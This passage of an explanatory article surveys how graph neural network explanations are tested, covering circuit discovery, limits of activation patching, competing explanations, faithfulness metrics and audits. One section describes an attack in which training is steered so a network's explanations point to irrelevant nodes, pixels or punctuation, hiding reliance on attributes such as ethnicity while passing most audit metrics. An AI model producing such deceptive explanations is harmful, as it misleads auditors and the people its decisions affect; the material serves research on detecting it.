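where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge. Earlier theory had predicted that the smallest network for two such rounds needs 10 connections. MINAR found exactly these among 18,240. On their own they had a test error of 0.0545, against 0.0578 for the full network, and removing them raised the error to more than 21,000. This was an easy case, though. Training had included a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and simply ranking the connections by the size of their weights found the same circuit.

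A second network also had to predict which nodes are reachable from the source. It did so perfectly on the test graphs, but the circuit showed that it had no separate procedure for this. Instead, it multiplied its distance estimate by −0.29 and added 2.65, so that a very large distance meant "unreachable". He and colleagues stress that even a large and varied test set had not exposed this shortcut. Perturbation might have exposed it, because the network received a separate source marker for each task. If the circuit is right, changing only the reachability marker should have little effect on the reachability answer.

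The third network learned seven tasks from a standard algorithm benchmark: breadth-first and depth-first search, the shortest-path algorithms of Dijkstra and Bellman–Ford, minimum spanning trees, and finding the nodes or edges whose removal splits a graph. Its test accuracy ranged from 36% for depth-first search to 98% for breadth-first search. Circuits with under 1% of the network's 99,712 connections overlapped strongly between related tasks, such as the three that depend on edge lengths. MINAR's patching scores were often no better than a simpler score, the gradient with respect to each weight.

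MINAR averages over nodes, so it can show which part of the shared rule matters but not which node applied it. It would miss the difference between the two models on the original square. In the version with coloured nodes, it could find a connection from the red mark in one model and from the blue mark in the other, provided the corrupted graph changes the colours. It could also distinguish the early and late networks, because their layers have different weights. In the path example, the gradient with respect to the smaller value is zero, so node 3's message would score zero in both models. A variant that averages gradients at points between the original and corrupted inputs would give node 3's message a nonzero score only if its value overtakes node 2's at some point between them.

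### What patching one place at a time can miss

Patching also has blind spots. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) analysed them mathematically and in language models in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. Suppose unit A feeds unit B, which always computes twice A's value. On the original input, A's value $a$ is 1 and B's value $b$ is 2. Two hypotheses about the output are $a + b$ and $a + b + (a-1)(b-2a)$.

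| Patch | $a$ | $b$ | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A set to 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| B set to 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| A set to 3 and B to 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

When the tester patches A, the network recomputes B, so $b - 2a$ stays at zero. When the tester patches B, A keeps its original value, so $a - 1$ is zero. So no single patch can distinguish the hypotheses, whatever value the tester uses. This is the argument behind Vu and Thai's theorems, applied to tests inside the network.

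The problem grows with the number of units. If the connections are linear like this one, single patches fix only 7 combinations of the 10 independent coefficients in a cubic formula for two units, leaving 30.0% undetermined. For five units, they fix 16 out of 56, leaving 71.4% undetermined. Other connections leave less undetermined. Kadu and colleagues proved that no polynomial term can stay hidden with idealised softmax connections, the kind attention uses.

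They then examined 185 runs of three language models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. No cubic term was completely undetectable with single patches. But in 171 runs, the interaction most easily missed with single patches was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both places at once. So in trained models, single patches usually give weak evidence about such interactions rather than none.

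The remedy is to run the missing tests. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the output with A's value replaced by $u$ and B's by $v$, and let 0 stand for "left at its original value". The quantity to measure is

$$Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

which is the same interaction formula as for two edges in the four-output example. It is zero when B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed.

Kadu and colleagues measured interactions between components in a well-known circuit of GPT-2 small that picks the right name to complete a sentence about two people. For example, if Mary and John are out shopping and John hands someone a drink, the circuit supplies "Mary". Changing an earlier component of the circuit altered the effect of a later one by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, although individual combinations of values could deviate much more. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts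 also found small interactions, but the comparison with unrelated components was inconclusive, so the researchers still call the result exploratory. They also set the later component's output to chosen values, so the test doesn't cover how the earlier component changes that output.

They could not have inferred the small interaction from single patches. A cubic model fitted to the single-patch data missed the measured interactions by a median of 7.45 on the model's output scale, while a guess of zero missed by 0.010.

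### One network, many explanations

More interventions can fill such gaps, but another kind of ambiguity can remain even when the researcher knows every weight. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained ordinary feedforward networks on logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

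They first tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, which is ambiguous because a unit holds a number and the reader has to decide which numbers count as "true". For example, a unit that adds the two inputs holds 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if everything above 0 counts as true, and "and" if only 2 does. A reading was valid if the gates assigned to later units followed from those assigned to earlier ones. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

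The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", among other ways. For each algorithm, the researchers searched for units whose values matched its intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing those values and checking whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

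The ambiguity increased with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations but did not eliminate the ambiguity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

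Méloux and colleagues had many descriptions of one model, which is a different problem from Vu and Thai's, where two models gave the same responses. Whether node 2 sends node 1 a message in the second layer has a single answer, which anyone with access to the model's internals can look up. An explanation becomes ambiguous when it goes beyond such facts and claims that certain units form *the* circuit, or that a unit computes "or".

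This ambiguity also affects how much a successful circuit search proves. The MINAR experiments showed that a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, but all 85 XOR circuits passed the same test. The shortest-path circuit has more support because the network failed without it and theory had predicted it, though nobody counted the alternative circuits.

### Is one correct explanation necessary?

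Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. On this view, it isn't a problem if two different explanations both meet that standard. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

The reply is sound as long as the user knows which changes the explanation has to predict. The early and late networks are interchangeable for someone who only changes inputs, but not for the engineer who removes the third layer. Similarly, if two separate circuits can each compute XOR, an engineer who disables one to remove the behaviour may find that the other still produces it.

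Stricter criteria could reduce the number of competing explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one in these experiments, and an extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. A more promising criterion, from the theory of causal abstraction, requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify each part it leaves out. In the earlier example of two units that copy the same input, this would rule out both "only A matters" and "only B matters". Méloux and colleagues do not show that this criterion would leave just one explanation, and they note that the computations may be too hard for large networks. Their networks were tiny, and it is unknown how much of the ambiguity carries over to large models.

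If several explanations remain, researchers can still report how far their tests narrowed the choice. Kadu and colleagues cite two position papers from 2026 that call for this kind of reporting. Lin and Liu ask researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ask them to specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions they used, and the explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. In the square example, a researcher who had only changed features would have to report both routes as possible. A researcher who had also blocked node 2's message in the second layer, and seen the output drop from 5 to 0, could report that the prediction depends on that message.

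## What such an explanation can be trusted for

Most people who receive an explanation cannot look inside the network, so the usual way to check the explanation is to run the network again on altered graphs. Changing the parts that the explanation highlights should affect the prediction, and changing the rest should not.

### How researchers score an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network used to reach its prediction. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, express seven common measures of faithfulness in one form. Divide the graph $G$ into the explanation $R$ and everything else, $C$. The explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to $C$ affects the output, and strictly necessary if every change to $R$ does. Nobody can try every change, so a metric samples some and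 averages their effects:

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big]$$

The distribution $p_R$ produces altered graphs that still contain $R$, $p_C$ produces ones that still contain $C$, and $d$ measures how much the output changes. A good explanation has a small Suf and a large Nec. The metrics differ in how they alter the graph. "Fidelity minus" removes all of $C$, while "robust fidelity minus" deletes random edges from it. "Fidelity plus" and "robust fidelity plus" make the corresponding changes to $R$.

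These scores use the same kind of evidence as the explanations they evaluate, so they miss the same things. A metric that changes only features gives an explanation the same score for both models on the square, even if the explanation includes a route that only one of them uses. Unless a metric deletes edges at individual time steps, a high score is no evidence about where a model stores its memory.

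### Metrics that disagree

An explanation can pass one metric and fail another. Azzolin and colleagues proved that, for some networks and graphs, changing which perturbations a metric uses can move the score from one end of its scale to the other. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of the edges $c$ and $d$ is present, and "no" otherwise. The graph at hand has both edges, and the explanation includes neither. If the metric deletes everything outside the explanation, both edges are removed, the output stays "no", and the explanation passes. If it instead deletes one of the two edges at a time, the output changes to "yes" each time, and the explanation fails.

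The researchers also ranked three networks, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, by the sufficiency of their explanations on a synthetic dataset. On graphs unlike the training data, CIGA scored 85 and LECI 83 when the changes included swapping in parts of other graphs, but LECI scored 88 and CIGA 86 when the only changes were edge deletions. These gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the proof is better evidence than the ranking. Either way, a bank that reports a faithfulness score also has to report which changes it tried.

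Some metrics don't penalize explanations for including irrelevant edges. Suppose a one-layer network makes a prediction for node 1 at the end of a long line of nodes. Only the edge to node 2 can matter. One explanation contains just that edge, and another contains the whole line. Removing either explanation cuts node 1 off from its only neighbour, so fidelity plus gives both the same score. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead. Deleting one edge at random always removes the relevant edge from the one-edge explanation, but does so only one time in ten if the explanation has ten edges. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the score on their proposed metric fell from 54 to 34, while robust fidelity plus rose from 18 to 21.

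However, perfect faithfulness is not always a useful goal. Some networks are injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different outputs. Any change to the part of the graph that feeds into a prediction then alters the output at least slightly, so a strictly sufficient explanation has to include that entire part, which is correct but uninformative. The explanation can be shorter only if the user tolerates some change in the output, for instance by requiring only that the predicted label stay the same.

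Kosan and colleagues checked necessity in a different way. They removed the explanations from the graphs, trained a new network on what was left, and found that it could predict about as well as the original. They conclude that explainers capture only some of the signals in the data. But the new network may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored, so the test shows that the data contain other evidence for the label, but not that the original network used it.

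### Sufficient alone, or whatever else is present

Sufficiency has two meanings. The factual explanations described earlier are the smallest subgraphs on which the network makes the same prediction as on the whole graph. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) calls these "trivial explanations" and shows how little they can reveal.

Suppose one classifier answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another answers "yes" if every node has at least one edge. On a triangle both answer "yes", and for both the smallest subgraph that keeps the answer, the trivial explanation, is a single edge with its two end nodes. The two classifiers have the same trivial explanations on every graph where they agree, so a user who collected all of these explanations still could not tell which classifier was which. But the classifiers compute different functions,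 since the first answers "yes" and the second "no" on a graph with one edge and one isolated node. Perturbation can distinguish them, but an explanation that reports only the smallest subgraph leaves out the information needed to do so.

Prime implicant explanations, which come from logic, meet a stricter standard. Such an explanation must keep the prediction both on its own and when any other part of the original graph is added back, and no smaller part of it may do the same. On the triangle, one edge still meets this standard for the classifier that looks for any edge. One edge fails for the classifier that checks every node, because adding the third node without its edges changes the prediction to "no". An explanation for that classifier needs two edges, which together touch all three nodes.

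The two standards coincide when a network outputs "yes" because a particular motif is present, since adding more of the graph can't remove the motif. In general they differ, and the stricter one takes a lot of computation to check because there are many ways to add the omitted edges back. Azzolin and colleagues also note that prime implicant explanations can be too large to be useful.

### Networks that explain themselves

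GNNExplainer and similar methods are post-hoc, which means that someone applies them to a finished network. A self-explainable GNN instead produces an explanation along with each prediction. It has an extractor $e$, which selects a subgraph $R$ of the input, and a classifier $g$, which predicts the label from $R$ alone:

$$f(G) = g(e(G)), \qquad R = e(G)$$

This design can produce unfaithful explanations. Although the classifier receives only the explanation, the extractor receives the whole graph and can encode the answer in its choice of subgraph.

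In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with graphs of red and blue nodes. Each graph also has one green and one violet node, which have no edges. The correct label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. Suppose the extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the green node if the label should be 0 and the violet node if it should be 1. The classifier then maps green to 0 and violet to 1. The network is always right, but its explanation is always a node that every graph contains, so the node's presence in a graph can't indicate the label. Swapping the roles of green and violet wouldn't change any prediction. The researchers call such explanations degenerate.

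Training objectives can provably reward this arrangement in full. The theorem assumes that each graph has one correct label, that the extractor makes all-or-nothing choices, and that every graph contains a set of nodes like the green and violet ones, with one node available for each label. Under these conditions, five published designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) can reach the lowest possible expected loss with explanations that consist only of these nodes. Roughly speaking, the objectives reward correct labels and concise explanations, and no explanation is more concise than a single node that encodes the label. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find such a solution.

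An attacker can steer training towards an irrelevant explanation. The researchers chose one for each label and added a term to the training loss that rewards the extractor for selecting it. They attacked three designs (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN) on four datasets: the coloured graphs, images of handwritten digits, molecules, and sentences from reviews. The planted explanations included background pixels for the digits and a comma or full stop for the sentences.

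In 11 of the 12 cases, the networks' explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score above 92%, where 100% is a perfect match. The exception was SMGNN on the sentences, which scored 59% on a test set unlike its training data but 96.5% on more familiar sentences. The attack never lowered average accuracy by more than two percentage points, and for DIR on the digits it raised accuracy from 42% to 95%. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks whose explanations closely matched what a human would expect but left out other attributes the networks relied on. A convincing explanation can therefore hide the use of a protected attribute, such as ethnicity.

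The attack requires control over training. An outside hacker rarely has that control, but the company that trains and sells the model does, and it may also have to justify the model's decisions.

### Which audits catch a planted explanation

Azzolin and colleagues tested how well an auditor, given graphs and their explanations, could use each of several metrics to reject the unfaithful explanations. They used the planted explanations, all of which should be rejected, and allowed 50 changes per graph for each metric. The table gives the percentage of explanations rejected with each metric, as a range over the three designs.

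| What the metric changes | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes everything outside the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Deletes random edges outside it | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swaps the rest for part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Removes the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

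Each of the existing metrics in the table does badly on at least one dataset, and the coloured graphs show why. In a graph with three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet, the label is 0 and the explanation is the green node. Deleting edges doesn't change the number of nodes of any colour, so the prediction stays at 0. Keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, which counts as a tie, so the prediction is still 0. The explanation passes both tests even though the network predicts the label by counting red and blue nodes.

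Removing only the three red nodes exposes it. Blue nodes are now in the majority, the extractor selects violet, and the prediction changes to 1. The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which Azzolin and colleagues introduce, looks for such cases among all the graphs that lie between the explanation and the full graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

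EST is the largest change in output found, whereas an average would give little weight to a single revealing change. An explanation with an EST of zero meets the stricter standard of sufficiency, because nothing else in the graph can affect the prediction while the explanation is present.

In practice, EST can only sample these graphs. With 50 samples, it missed about half of the planted explanations for the coloured graphs. Allowing more samples raised the rejection rate to about 65%, while other metrics levelled off at about 17% or did not improve. An explanation may pass only because of which graphs were sampled. EST can also wrongly reject an explanation, because some of the altered graphs are unlike anything in the training data. The researchers accept this because they consider it worse to let a deceptive explanation pass.

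EST also can't detect padding, since an explanation that includes the entire graph always passes. Because it relies only on predictions for altered graphs, it has the same blind spots as the other metrics.

### Degenerate explanations without an attacker

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same designs normally, with settings that favour small explanations. On the coloured graphs, DIR and SMGNN were at least 98% accurate and highlighted green and violet nodes. On the digits, SMGNN was 87% accurate and highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On the sentences, DIR highlighted punctuation and words such as "the", and EST rejected about half of its explanations.

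Other networks did better. GSAT selected the digit rather than the background, and SMGNN selected emotional words in the sentences. EST rejected fewer than 5% of the explanations in each case. It rejected none of GSAT's explanations for the sentences, but only because GSAT returned the whole sentence every time.

It is less clear how often this happens with typical settings, because the researchers forced DIR to select 1% of the nodes in the coloured graphs instead of the original 50%, and 10% instead of 60% in the sentences. One or two nodes can hardly show which colour is in the majority, so a tight limit all but forces the network to encode the answer.

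None of this shows that post-hoc explainers encode labels in irrelevant nodes. Huang, Shirani and Luo examined a related risk for them in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2024). Many explainers derive from the graph information bottleneck, an objective that asks for a subgraph $G'$ with as little information as possible about the input $G$ and as much as possible about the label $Y$:

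$$\min_{G'}\; I(G, G') + \alpha\, H(Y \mid G')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. If a single predicted label captures everything the graph reveals about $Y$, an explanation that depends only on that label can provably minimise this objective.

The argument replaces the subgraph from any optimal explainer with a random one, drawn from those the explainer produces for graphs with the same predicted label. The new subgraph is just as informative about the label and at most as informative about the input, so the objective can't get worse. As written, the objective limits only the subgraph's expected size, so the replacement may not be part of the input graph. This problem doesn't arise with green and violet nodes because every graph contains them.

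Feeding the subgraph to the network under study and comparing its prediction with the label prevents an explainer from inventing a code. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already do this, although their designers justified it as a shortcut for computing the original objective. A fixed network that counts red and blue nodes would not output 1 for a violet node alone, so violet could not pass as an explanation for that label. Green could still pass as an explanation for the label 0, because a green node alone leaves red and blue tied at zero, and the network outputs 0 for a tie. The check therefore doesn't ensure that the smallest sufficient subgraph is informative.

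### Two changed edges

Even an explanation that passes such tests may change greatly when the graph changes slightly. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) built an attack that adds or deletes at most two edges. The attack must not delete any edge in the original explanation, and it must keep the network's prediction correct and the graph's overall structure similar.

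On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the attack replaced 64.8% of the edges in the explanations from GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. It replaced the most, 69.9%, for GSAT, which is self-explainable. Changing two edges at random replaced between 26% and 45%, so a large part of the instability on this dataset occurs without an attack. The altered graphs also changed the explanations from explainers that the attack had not targeted. GraphSVX, which uses only the network's outputs, lost between 26% and 50% of its explanatory edges, depending on the dataset.

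The researchers describe how someone could exploit this on a social network. Suppose the graph neural network has correctly identified a malicious user, and the explainer points to that user's links with other malicious accounts. If the user adds a few links to ordinary people, the explainer may point to those instead, and the platform may suspect the wrong accounts.

The attack measures how much an explanation changes, not whether the new one is wrong. If a graph contains redundant evidence, both explanations may be correct. Kosan and colleagues found signs of this when they ran explainers with different random seeds on the same network and graphs. Two runs of GNNExplainer shared roughly six of their ten edges on one set of molecules and only three on a dataset of film collaborations. The explanations preserved the prediction about equally well in each run, which suggests that several were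 equally good. RCExplainer, another perturbation-based method, was much more consistent.

Self-explainable networks can even contradict themselves. When they receive their own explanation as input, they may highlight different edges. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace this to message passing. Reducing the weight of some edges changes the messages around the others, and with them the scores. On a benchmark with known motifs, the scores changed mainly for edges outside the motif. The researchers therefore lower an edge's score $m$ according to the difference $\Delta$ between the two runs:

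$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\Delta)\,m\big)$$

With $\eta = 1$, an edge that scores 0.9 in one run and 0.5 in the next ends up at 0.54. This correction improved the explanations and required only one additional run. However, a stable explanation can still be unfaithful. In the example with coloured nodes, an extractor that receives only the green node finds a tie between red and blue and selects green again, so this degenerate explanation is perfectly stable.

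Defences against deliberate attacks can offer limited guarantees. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two earlier defences were ineffective against the 2024 attack. The paper's own method, XGNNCert, assigns every possible edge to one of several groups by a fixed rule. It builds one altered graph from each group, adds some edges that the original graph may not contain, and runs the network and an explainer on each. It then returns the label and the explanation with the most votes. Changing one edge of the input affects at most one altered graph, so an attacker who changes a few edges can change only a few votes.

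On a synthetic dataset whose correct explanation has five edges, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of them would remain in the explanation after any edge changes up to a limit that averaged 6.2 edges. This guarantee concerns stability, and the explanation describes the combined vote rather than the original network's prediction on the original graph. Renumbering the nodes can also change the explanation, because the grouping rule uses their numbers.

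*ATEX-CF* (2026) notes that counterfactual explainers have mostly deleted edges, while adversarial attacks often add them, and it combines the two approaches. Adding an edge might flip a prediction that no deletion flips, so an explainer that only deletes edges can't show that a prediction is safe from small changes.

### When the network's reasons don't matter

An explanation can be useful for some purposes even if nobody knows whether it is faithful. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Felix Wong and colleagues used explanations to search for antibiotics. They measured how well about 39,000 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained graph neural networks on the results, and applied the networks to about 12 million other compounds. For each promising compound, an explainer searched for a small part of the molecule that the networks still predicted to be active on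 its own.

The researchers grouped compounds by substructures from the explanations and tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Active compounds were more common in these groups. One group worked against MRSA, a form of Staphylococcus aureus that resists many antibiotics, and reduced infections in mice.

The explanation only had to point to substructures worth testing, because laboratory experiments then determined whether the compounds killed bacteria. The compounds would have killed the bacteria just as well if the networks had relied on some other feature that usually accompanies the substructure, so the laboratory success doesn't show that the networks used the substructure itself. The explainer also didn't reveal how the drug works. The Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* reports evidence that the compounds disrupt an energy gradient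 across the bacterial membrane, which cells need to produce ATP, the molecule in which they store energy.

A wrong explanation in such a search leads to some wasted experiments. Li and colleagues warn that a manipulated graph could lead a drug-discovery tool to recommend harmful drugs, but testing each candidate before use makes that danger much smaller. A customer who is refused a loan has no such protection, because no later experiment will show whether the bank's stated reason was the real one.

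### Matching the claim to the test

The evidence an explanation needs therefore depends on the conclusion drawn from it. A single altered run is enough for some claims, such as that an edge is necessary for a prediction. Claims about the model's internal computation need other tests, such as changing a stored value. In the memory example, setting node 1's stored value to zero before the second time step lowers the receiver model's output from 5 to 1 and leaves the source model's at 5.

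Showing that a model does *not* use something is harder. Suppose a bank says that its fraud model doesn't use customers' nationality. An explanation that omits nationality is weak evidence, since the explanations of the attacked networks also omitted what those networks relied on. A better test is to change the nationality in the input and run the model again. A different output refutes the bank's claim, but an unchanged output supports it only for that customer, because another value may be masking the effect, as node 2's value masked node 3's on the path.

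A model whose output never changes with the nationality entry may still infer nationality from other data, such as the countries a customer sends money to. Changing only the entry can't reveal this, so the bank has to say whether its claim covers such substitutes, and the auditor has to test them separately.

| Claim | Test it requires | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| This subgraph suffices on its own | Run the model on the subgraph alone | Inputs and outputs |
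| This subgraph suffices whatever else is present | Run the model on every graph between the subgraph and the full graph; a sample can only refute the claim | Inputs and outputs |
| This edge is necessary for the prediction | Delete the edge from the full graph and check whether the prediction changes | Inputs and outputs |
| The message went through this node | Read the node's messages in the relevant layer; overwrite them to check whether the prediction depends on them | Internals |
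| The model keeps its memory here | Overwrite the stored value between time steps, or delete edges at single time steps and compare the outputs | Internals, or control of the graph at each step |
| The output does not depend on a protected attribute | Change the attribute for every permitted combination of the other inputs, or prove the claim from the weights; one changed output refutes it | Inputs and outputs to refute it; usually the weights to prove it |
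| The model does not infer the attribute from other data | Identify possible substitutes and vary them; check whether internal states encode the attribute and whether altering that information changes the output | Inputs, outputs and internals |
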